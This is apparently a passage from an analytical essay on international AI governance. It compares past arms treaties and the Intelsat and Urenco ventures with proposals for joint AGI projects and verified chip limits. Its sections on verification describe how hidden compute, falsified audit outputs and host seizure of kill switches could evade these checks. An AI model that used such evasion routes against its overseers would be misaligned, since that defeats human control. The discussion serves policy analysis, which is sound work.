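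The treaty stopped an expensive race. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the conference by proposing that the three leading navies scrap 66 ships, some of them still under construction. The navies got rid of most of these ships and began very few new capital ships before 1937.

The Japanese navy had wanted seven tons for every ten American tons. Naval planners often assumed that a fleet's fighting strength grew with the square of its size, so a 10:7 ratio would give Japan 49 per cent of American strength, and 10:6 only 36 per cent. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables and learned that Tokyo would settle for six if it had to, so Hughes held out for 10:6.

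In return, Japan got a commitment from Britain and the United States not to strengthen their fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including Hong Kong, Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet that crossed the ocean to fight Japan would therefore have lacked a secure base nearby. The negotiators were comparing what each navy could do in a likely war as well as its tonnage, and on the first measure Japan was closer to equal than the 5:3 tonnage ratio suggests.

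The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a navy could build, so Britain, Japan and the United States soon began building cruisers of about the maximum size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop them, but a further treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the heaviest type to 18 ships for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Some of Japan's cruisers also exceeded the weight limit. British admirals had expected spies to miss small violations like this but thought the violations would hardly matter.

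Some of the cancelled ships became aircraft carriers. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted two of its unfinished ships into Akagi and Kaga. The treaty allowed these conversions and also limited carriers, but few people in 1922 realized how important carriers would become. Akagi and Kaga were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

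Japan left the treaty openly. Many of its naval officers had always resented the ratio, and in December 1934 the government gave the required two years' notice. At another London conference, Japan demanded full equality. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out in January 1936. The next year Japan began building the battleship Yamato, nearly twice the treaty's old limit of 35,000 tons.

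An agreement that everyone can monitor may therefore still end when one party no longer wants it. Coe and Vaynman blame political change in Japan and Germany for the collapse of the naval treaties, and their trade-off explains why the powers could reach the treaties better than it explains why the treaties ended. It is also unclear what the case implies about parity. Britain and the United States had equal limits and stayed in the system, but they had little reason to fight each other. Japan had a lower limit and eventually rejected it, but its government was determined to conquer an empire in China and might have wanted more ships even with an equal limit.

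### Equal launchers, unequal warheads

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back. The Soviets, who had been far behind in long-range missiles ten years earlier, now had more of them than the Americans. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements that May. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines).

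After permitted replacements, the agreement allowed the United States about 1,700 launchers and the Soviet Union about 2,400. American leaders could accept the lower limit because the agreement left out bombers, of which the United States had more, and because the United States led in the technology for putting several warheads on one missile. The two sides had parity only in the loose sense that their advantages roughly offset each other.

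Satellites made the agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman compare it with a similar freeze proposal that failed in 1964, when neither side could check the other without inspectors. By 1972 each could count the other's silos and submarines from space. Both also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

But a satellite couldn't count the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I didn't limit them. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. Those 1,046 launchers could carry some 6,600 warheads, each with its own target, without breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several warheads in the mid-1970s.

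This change made the balance more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, destroying all the enemy's silos would take 2,000 missiles, more than the attacker has. With ten warheads per missile, it would take 200, leaving 800 in reserve. Both sides still have 1,000 missiles, but now each could gain a lot by firing first. Submarines at sea limited the danger.

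Negotiators didn't limit warheads partly because inspection was difficult, but also because the United States was ahead and didn't want to stop, and the Soviet Union didn't want to stay behind. American officials had worried since the 1960s that inspections of missile warheads would give away secrets, but a ban on flight tests would have been much easier to monitor from outside. In 1970, Washington proposed a ban on multiple warheads that required inspections it had good reason to think Moscow would refuse, and Moscow proposed one that would have let it continue testing.

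The ABM Treaty lasted much longer. It allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, later reduced to one site. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. People who disagreed about why arms control mattered could therefore all support it. In 1983 American intelligence satellites spotted a serious violation, a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States withdrew lawfully in 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear powers.

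The limits on launchers were less durable. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, though both governments said they would continue to observe it. A second SALT treaty in 1979 set equal ceilings and, for the first time, limited the number of missiles with several warheads, but the US Senate never approved it. Both sides had already built so many of these missiles that a cap could do little more than slow further growth.

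### Reagan's offer to share

President Ronald Reagan wanted defences to replace the vulnerability that the ABM Treaty preserved. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles useless by shooting them down. Neither superpower had anything close to such a defence, but the United States led in the computers and sensors needed to build one.

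Even an imperfect defence could help an attacker. Suppose South has 1,000 warheads and North can stop 90 per cent of those fired. If South fires first, 100 get through. If North fires first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, South has 100 left to fire and only ten get through. Soviet leaders could therefore see SDI as preparation for a first strike even if Reagan meant it as a shield.

Reagan raised the idea of sharing missile defences with the Soviet Union in a televised debate during the 1984 election campaign. His opponent, Walter Mondale, objected to giving Moscow America's most advanced technology. In July 1986 Reagan made a more definite offer in a letter to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. If either side wanted to deploy defences after 1991, it would first have to propose a plan for sharing them and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of negotiation produced no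 agreement, either side could deploy alone.

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and repeated that he would share the results. Gorbachev said he could not take this offer seriously, since the United States would not even share milking equipment with the Soviet Union. The summit ended without a deal.

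Gorbachev had good reasons for doubt. The promise would have to be kept in the 1990s, long after Reagan had left office, and Mondale's reaction suggested how a successor might view it. This was a commitment problem, because the United States would be asked to give away its advantage just when that advantage had become real. Under the July letter, the United States could also keep the technology if negotiations failed. And sharing it would have weakened the defence, since engineers who know exactly how a defence works are well placed to find ways through it.

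The trade-off between transparency and security explains little of this failure. No inspection could have shown whether a future president would hand over a finished system, although inspectors might have checked whether SDI tests stayed in the laboratory. The argument over SDI also became less urgent once each side stopped treating it as a condition for every other agreement. Early in 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles, and the two governments signed a treaty on them in December.

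### What carries over to AI

An agreement on AI would almost certainly shift effort to whatever it does not limit. If North and South each accepted a limit on compute (the chips and processing used to train and run AI), they would have more reason to look for better algorithms, as the naval powers turned to cruisers. If North then doubled the efficiency of its algorithms every six months while South's stayed the same, after a year North would get four times as much from the same chips, but an inspector who counted only chips would still find the two sides equal.

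An AI agreement could also repeat Baruch's order of concessions. It might begin with a census of all large data centres and end with the leader giving up its most advanced work. South would then have to reveal its sites before North had given up anything important, and North could sabotage them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a staged version and several ways to find existing chips and bring them under monitoring. Stages are sensible, but each has to be acceptable to a government that thinks the other might stop there. North could, for instance, pause its most advanced training when South opened its first sites.

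A promise to share decisive AI would meet the same disbelief as Reagan's. A government that refuses to sell its rival advanced chips will struggle to convince that rival it would later hand over something far more powerful. A promise to share continuously, as in Stafford and Trager's pact, is easier to believe because the rival can see when the sharing stops. Governments may also find it easier to share what a technology produces than the technology itself, as they have done through the satellite company Intelsat and the uranium enrichment company Urenco.

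Counting is likely to be harder. Large data centres, like battleships and silos, take time to build and are difficult to hide. But their use, like the number of warheads in a missile, is hard to see from outside, and one of two identical buildings might be serving customers while the other trains a decisive system. Governments between the wars gave up on limiting air forces because they couldn't separate civil from military aviation, and the problem is worse for AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma for states, which want to limit military competition without losing valuable civilian uses.

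One way to avoid this problem is to restrict both military and civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanized vehicles, which would have been easier to monitor than a ban on tanks but very costly to their economies. A ban on all very large data centres would similarly be easier to monitor but economically costly.

Governments also had more time to respond to cheating under older agreements. A battleship took about three years to build, so if spies needed four months to notice one, it would be only about a ninth finished. If a side that broke an AI agreement needed only six months to gain a decisive lead, the same four-month delay would leave its rival two months to respond. Coe and Vaynman's result that a deal is always possible when inspection reveals nothing except compliance assumes that neither side can usually gain much before the other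 can react. That assumption fits warships much better than AI that is speeding up its own development.

Ownership also matters. Hughes could offer to scrap American battleships because his government owned them. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies do most AI development and are likely to continue regardless of what governments do. Governments would therefore find it harder to keep their promises, though they might accept inspection more readily because, by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspectors learn fewer military secrets at an ordinary company than at an army base. This benefit would shrink if the same data centres also served the armed forces.

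Rivals may also be less comfortable with rough equality in AI than they were with rough equality in missiles. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. The United States could accept having 700 fewer launchers than the Soviet Union because the extra ones would not have let Moscow win a war. North might be much less willing to accept a small deficit in AI if it thought South could build on its lead.

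The gaps that weakened past agreements may also have been one reason governments signed them. Admirals who lost battleships could still have cruisers and carriers, and generals who gave up missile defences could still have more warheads. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Baruch Plan tried to do this and failed. If decisive AI has no substitute either, a treaty that only limits it will be very hard to negotiate, which is why the paper goes on to consider an international monopoly.

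## One project owned by several rivals

If North and South jointly owned a single AI system through an international monopoly, neither would have to worry that the other would launch a rival system first. With separate systems, that worry remains even if both finish in the same week. Tan's prize-sharing remedy reduces the loss from coming second, while a joint project removes the second entrant.

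A shared project works only while nobody builds a competing system outside it and no partner takes enough from it to finish alone. Partners may stop fearing a surprise launch and start fearing that one of them is about to leave or seize the machines.

### Compute, weights and control

The partners could share compute, the model's trained weights, or control over how anyone uses the finished AI.

If North and South share only compute, each can use its time on the data centre to secretly train its own model. The country that hosts the data centre can also seize it.

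Sharing the weights gives each partner a full copy of the current model, which nobody can take back. But South could secretly improve its copy, and North could run far more copies if it had far more chips.

With shared control, the AI would run only for purposes that both partners approved, so extra chips would give neither an advantage. The host might still override the controls. Either partner could also withhold approval until the other gave way on something unrelated, such as a trade dispute.

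### An American majority with foreign vetoes

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the most detailed design, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI" after the satellite organization. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he admits many of the specifics are probably wrong but argues that concrete terms are easier to criticize.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, and he leaves China out because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it.

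The United States would own 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them. Countries that followed the project's rules would share 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23. Because votes would be proportional to shares, the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

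The founders' condition matters because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, enough to reach two-thirds by itself. The founders' condition would still require five of the other eight to agree, but the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's proposal omits that condition.

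Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill includes this only "if technically feasible". But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the machines at that moment may be able to copy it.

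Members would promise not to train any model outside the project with more than 10^27 calculations unless the project approved it. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Non-members that kept to the same limit would get access to the project's models, a share of its profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

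### Designs with room for a rival

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a stricter monopoly that any country could join. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training above 10^24 calculations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, and members would monitor the supply of chips.

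The laboratory would be cut off from the internet and located in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones and move on to more capable ones only after proving these safe. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They also acknowledge that they have not addressed whether governments would accept the ban, the hardest part of the plan.

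Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two main rivals to own the project jointly. They imagine a merger of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would divide the compute for running these versions roughly equally, because otherwise one side might have 10,000 times as many copies as the other.

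Goldstein and Salib considered a simpler arrangement in which each country gave the other its best model, but either country could hide a better one. OpenSeek is supposed to solve this by being the best laboratory in the world, so that there is no better model to hide. But a secret American laboratory could use everything OpenSeek learned and pull slightly ahead by adding its own discoveries. Goldstein and Salib have to argue that OpenSeek would absorb so much talent and compute that too little would remain for a serious competitor.

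OpenSeek would also have one developer but two users, because each government would end up with its own version of the model and its own chips to run it on. If the model were decisive, the two governments would face the same choice about launching first as rivals that had built separate systems.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or several ordinary companies, most likely American, would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares could carry 10 or 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 990 shares with one vote each and 10 with 1,000 votes each, a country that bought 200 of the one-vote shares would get 20 per cent of the profits but less than 2 per cent of the votes.

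Bostrom accepts that China might invest heavily and still keep its own project. He thinks the investment might at least make that project seem less urgent.

| Design | Place for China | Frontier development elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Could buy in later, but not as a founder | Needs the project's approval |
| MAGIC | Could join like any other state | Illegal everywhere |
| Open global investment | Could buy shares | Legal in the basic version |
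| OpenSeek | Equal partner of the United States | Allowed, as long as OpenSeek stays ahead |

### The rival left outside

An allied project could make the race with an excluded rival worse. MacAskill wants the project to make its training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that it has enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. China would then resemble Powell's declining state, with a reason to act before the project succeeded.

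The benefits on offer to outsiders seem too small to change this. Half of the 10 per cent of profits reserved for well-behaved countries would be split equally among them and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get a little under 1 per cent of the profits. Even if it joined and bought every share on sale, it would have less than 24 per cent of the votes, too few to block a major decision alone. The countries promising to respect its sovereignty would also be the ones about to gain decisive capability.

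MacAskill lists excluding China as a drawback of his plan and defends the choice mainly on grounds of feasibility. Current advice on American policy supports his pessimism, since it calls for far less cooperation than OpenSeek would require. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two governments limit their AI talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and not negotiate over access to American models.

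### How Intelsat divided control

Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes share a technology it could develop alone. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, the United States could have built a satellite communications network without partners. It shared the project because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries and wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a network that mainly served rich countries. COMSAT, a private company Congress created in 1962, managed the system.

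The founding treaty of 1964 divided ownership, costs and votes in the same proportions. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. New members could take at most 17 per cent in total, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion. The American share could therefore not fall below about 50.6 per cent.

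Fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European support. If the members could not agree on certain launches, budgets or contracts within 60 days, the number of extra votes needed fell to 8.5, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

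In return for its early control, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, told COMSAT's history project that Intelsat had until then been "very much a creature of the United States". Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), each member's share was based on its use of the system, and nobody could cast more than 40 per cent of the board's votes. Most decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 per cent could still block one unless all but three of the governors supported it.

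Forethought points out that everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up influence it expected to lose anyway. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make the same bargain.

The treaty also let any country leave on three months' notice, but limited what it could do afterwards. Members could use inventions from the joint contracts royalty-free, but only for the joint system, and these rights did not cover rocket technology. A country that left would understand satellites but might have no way to launch one. France and West Germany met this problem when they built the Symphonie satellite. According to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA's contract to launch it ruled out commercial use. Europe escaped this dependence only after it developed its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

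The Soviet Union did not belong to early Intelsat. In 1971 it started a competing system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. The Soviet Union could accept being behind because its armed forces had their own satellites and nobody could use a telephone network to dictate terms. Intelsat is good evidence that allies can share a valuable monopoly, but little evidence about whether rivals can share a decisive one.

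### Urenco and the stolen centrifuges

Urenco shares a technology much closer to a weapon. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. Its centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations, but similar machines can enrich it for bombs. Each country took a one-third stake, and all three governments had to agree before anyone could export the technology. No partner has left to build bombs with it, though Britain already had bombs and the other two had American protection.

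The damaging leak came from a subcontractor. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in Urenco's supply chain in 1972. Two years later he spent just over two weeks at the Almelo plant, helping translate German documents about a newer centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan used centrifuges based on those designs to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

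Pakistan owned no part of Urenco, so the partners had no share to threaten to take away. A joint AI project would have the same weakness with outsiders, who might benefit from theft sooner. Khan's colleagues needed years to build working centrifuges, but a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once.

The Urenco partners later supplied centrifuges to plants in France and the United States as "black boxes", which the operators could run without seeing the designs. An AI project could similarly let most members use a model over a network without giving them the weights.

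### Staying or leaving with the know-how

Suppose North and South own a project whose finished system will be worth 100. South's share is 40 per cent, so staying is worth 40 to it. If South leaves, it takes its researchers and a copy of the latest model and tries to finish alone. The winner of the new race gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Leaving also costs South 10 in sanctions and lost trade, so South should leave only if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent.

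That chance depends on how many chips South can keep. Suppose the remaining work would take six months with all of the project's chips, so either side would need 12 months with half of them. North would also lose three months reorganizing after the walkout, giving South a three-month lead. The chances in this table are guesses that allow for delays on both sides.

| Chips South can use after leaving | South finishes | North finishes | South's chance of winning | Value of leaving |
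|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 12 | Month 15 | 65% | 55 |
| A quarter | Month 24 | Month 11 | 10% | 0 |
| None for a year, then half | Month 24 | Month 15 | 20% | 10 |

South gains by leaving only if it can keep half of the chips and use them immediately. In the last row, the chips are still on South's territory, but North disables them with a kill switch and South needs a year to replace them. Leaving is then worth 10 to South instead of 55, even though South knows as much as before.

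A small shareholder has less to lose by leaving. In MacAskill's plan, the founders other than the United States would own just under 2 per cent each on average. With a 2 per cent share and the same cost of leaving, a country should leave if it thinks its chance of winning is above 12 per cent. Few of these countries would have enough chips for a chance that high. Membership would also give them some protection from domination, which is worth more to them than the profits.

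The host is harder to restrain. With 52 per cent, the United States would need a chance above 62 per cent. But half of the data centres and perhaps most of the developers would be on its territory, so it might well think its chance was that good.

Control of the hardware also becomes less useful as the work nears its end. Training the most advanced model takes an enormous number of chips, but running one copy takes far fewer. A partner that left with the finished weights would no longer have a race to win. By then the main protection would be the split encryption, or a rule that prevented any partner from holding the complete weights.

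### Seizure, delay and leaks

The country that hosts a joint project can shut out its partners, as the United States did to Britain in the 1940s. Bostrom recounts that by 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense.

Bostrom thinks shareholders would be safer than treaty partners. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the American Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, including foreigners' property. Rich and powerful Americans who held shares would also have a reason to oppose a seizure.

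Shared ownership would protect a rival's money better than its security. One of Bostrom's own examples is the Black Hills, which the United States seized from the Sioux in 1876–77 in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sioux were owed about $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land. A government that had lost access to decisive AI would probably not see money as an adequate substitute either.

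Bostrom therefore also suggests kill switches that no country could use alone. For example, nine countries might each hold a digital key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending signed messages. Any six countries could then shut them down by stopping their messages. This would be a deterrent if the host could not remove the mechanism first. But the host's engineers would have physical access to the machines and might have a very capable AI to help them.

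A single project would also concentrate power more than several competing ones. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. MacAskill replies that partners who fear one another will insist on checks. His draft treaty would rule out an AI loyal to any one country or person. It would also replace the first set of rules within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. He mainly compares this arrangement with a project the United States controls alone, and even a limited foreign veto would improve on that. But a majority that already had decisive AI might see no need to renegotiate, and the United States had much less to lose when it renegotiated Intelsat.

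International bodies are often slow, and a slow project could fall behind its competitors. To avoid this, Forethought proposes giving other countries a say in only a few decisions and letting the United States run the project from day to day. Intelsat was quick for an international body. Its founders signed their treaty two years after Congress created COMSAT, and the first satellite went up eight months later. They did this by negotiating in a small group and leaving the hardest questions for the permanent agreement, which took four more years. Two years would still be far too long if North were four months from decisive capability. Bostrom's plan could start sooner because investors can already buy shares in several of the companies involved, but it would leave competing projects in place.

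Secrets are hard to keep when staff come from many countries. Hausenloy and colleagues would vet the scientists, divide them into separate groups and forbid them to do similar work after they left. They would also let many countries join the ban but admit only a few people to the most sensitive research. Restricting access would make leaks less likely, but most members could not see for themselves what the laboratory was doing.

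Goldstein and Salib regard leaks between the partners as an advantage, since the aim is for both to advance together, but governments may disagree. When President Kennedy proposed a joint mission to the Moon, Khrushchev refused because he feared it would expose Soviet defence secrets, according to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*. Coe and Vaynman found the same fear behind many failures to agree on arms inspections. A new laboratory in a neutral country might ease this fear, because foreign scientists would not need to enter either side's own facilities. A merger like OpenSeek would be harder to accept, since each company would have to reveal its best methods before its government could be sure of getting anything in return.

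## Separate projects advancing in step under verification

If North and South keep separate AI projects, neither has to trust the other to host a joint laboratory, but each needs a way to know what the other is building and enough time to respond if the other cheats. The fullest proposal for this is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

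### The terms of the deal

The plan's authors looked for a deal that would benefit each side even if the other cheated as much as it could. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes three first steps:

- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
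- They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to the rest.
- They move almost all of these chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors can inspect.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling AI, but under a limit on its capability. Both countries would raise the limit at the same time and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make more capable systems safe.

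*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarizes four principles from an interview with Kokotajlo. The first is to buy time by prohibiting rapid, automated self-improvement. Companies would publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Several companies in several countries would reach comparable capability, which Kokotajlo expects to follow from the first two principles.

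The last principle is that progress should be reversible. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began. Each might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Or the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. The proposal's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that both sides would deliberately make themselves vulnerable.

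A shared limit would make the two countries' best AIs equally capable, but the country with more chips could still run more copies. Their economies might also grow at different rates. If they started equal and America's grew by 150 per cent a year while China's grew by 100 per cent, America's would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor, and has countries limit their growth to one doubling a year.

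### Checking chips and data centres

Auditors who know where a data centre is still have to find out whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Training normally involves much more communication between machines, because they have to keep exchanging updates to the whole model, while machines serving customers send out mostly text. If an update to a trillion-parameter model takes one byte per parameter, a rack of chips limited to sending 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to send one update, but could still send more than a million words of text every second. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this check, so auditors would need other checks.

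They could install network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on traffic inside the data centre are harder and would probably have to come in stages. Auditors could then rerun a random sample of the recorded work on the declared model and compare the results. If they rechecked one output in 1,000, someone who inserted 3,000 false ones would have about a 5 per cent chance of going undetected.

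Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten, preparation would take one to two years. Even then, inspectors could not cover everything. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to check some kinds of agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

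Smuggling shows how hard it can be to trace chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Under Plan A, the Chinese government would have to declare these chips, and American auditors could look for them inside China. But if Beijing meant to cheat, chips missing from American records would be the easiest to leave undeclared.

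### How long a hidden project would need

The plan projects that 98.5 per cent of existing chips would be tracked down, according to Astral Codex Ten. The other 1.5 per cent would be about one sixty-sixth of the declared stock. A hidden project could make up for having fewer chips by using more efficient algorithms, because its effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.

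If the hidden stock is a fraction h of the declared stock, and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the hidden project matches today's declared stock in effective compute after ln(1/h)/ln(g) years. If h is 1/66 and g is 6, that takes about 2.3 years.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.5% of chips hidden | 0.1% of chips hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |
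| 3 times | 3.8 years | 6.3 years |
| 2 times | 6.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 1.5 times | 10.3 years | 17.0 years |

The two columns roughly span the range given in *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). As quoted in a reader's comment, the paper estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could hide 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its central estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

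Slowing algorithmic progress is therefore essential to the plan. The paper calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Matching today's declared stock is a different milestone, and delaying even that for ten years would require algorithms to improve by no more than about 52 per cent a year.

A slower hidden project is also easier to catch. If spies have a one-in-five chance of finding it each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of staying hidden for 2.3 years but only about a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden for 10.3 years. If half its chips also failed every five years and it could not replace them, a project that would have taken 10.3 years would take 15.7, while one that would have taken 2.3 years would take only 2.5.

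But the hidden project may not need to match the whole declared stock. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the plan's team says the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. Algorithmic progress would make up the difference in 1.9 years if algorithms improved sixfold a year, and in 8.4 years if they improved 1.5-fold a year. The team puts the chance that a hidden project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040 at about 10 per cent.

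Published methods would help the hidden project too. Suppose its own researchers could make its algorithms 1.5 times as efficient each year, but reading other companies' research raised that to three times. With 1.5 per cent of chips hidden, the wait would fall from about ten years to under four. The authors therefore want declared projects to advance mainly by adding chips, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a chip. They also thought companies would invest less in discoveries they had to give away. A reader in a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project replied that the chance to publish attracts researchers. According to this reader, one of the authors has conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

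The declared projects would also keep growing. If everyone used the same published methods and the declared stock doubled every year, the hidden project would shrink from 1/66 of that stock to about 1/525 in three years. It could gain on the others only through secret discoveries. If its algorithms improved sixfold a year while the published ones stood still, it would match the declared stock after about 3.8 years. If the published algorithms also improved 1.5-fold a year, it would need about six years.

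However, because the declared projects would be obeying a limit, a hidden project would only have to pass that limit to have the most capable AI in the world. It would then have a few copies of a better system, while the declared projects would have far more copies of permitted ones. Raising the limit makes this kind of cheating less rewarding, which is one argument for advancing as fast as safety allows instead of pausing.

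### A breakthrough that needs few chips

All these calculations assume steady progress. Some critics of the plan expect researchers to find a fundamentally better way for machines to learn that could make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. A hidden project with one sixty-sixth of the chips might then have more than enough to build such an AI. In the discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one critic wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, and wanted American and Chinese officials and researchers to be constantly present in each other's laboratories.

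Secrecy might keep such a method from other countries, but both governments would have it. Another participant pointed out that each could then run many superintelligent systems without the other knowing. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad, and thought the main benefit of secrecy would be delay.

The plan's answer is that large jumps in efficiency at low levels of compute have been rare, and that people have long tried to build brain-like AI without success. It also raises the concern that banning researchers from speaking would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. Past failures are some evidence against a sudden breakthrough, but that evidence is weaker for a decade in which very large numbers of expert-level AIs could work on the problem. The plan would try to prevent such a breakthrough by monitoring what those AIs do and making sure that publicly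 released ones are bad at AI research.

### When the deal breaks down

The authors consider an open collapse much more likely than a successful hidden project. In the comment on Mowshowitz's post, the team member put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50 per cent. A country that left openly could use nearly all its chips, not just the few it had hidden.

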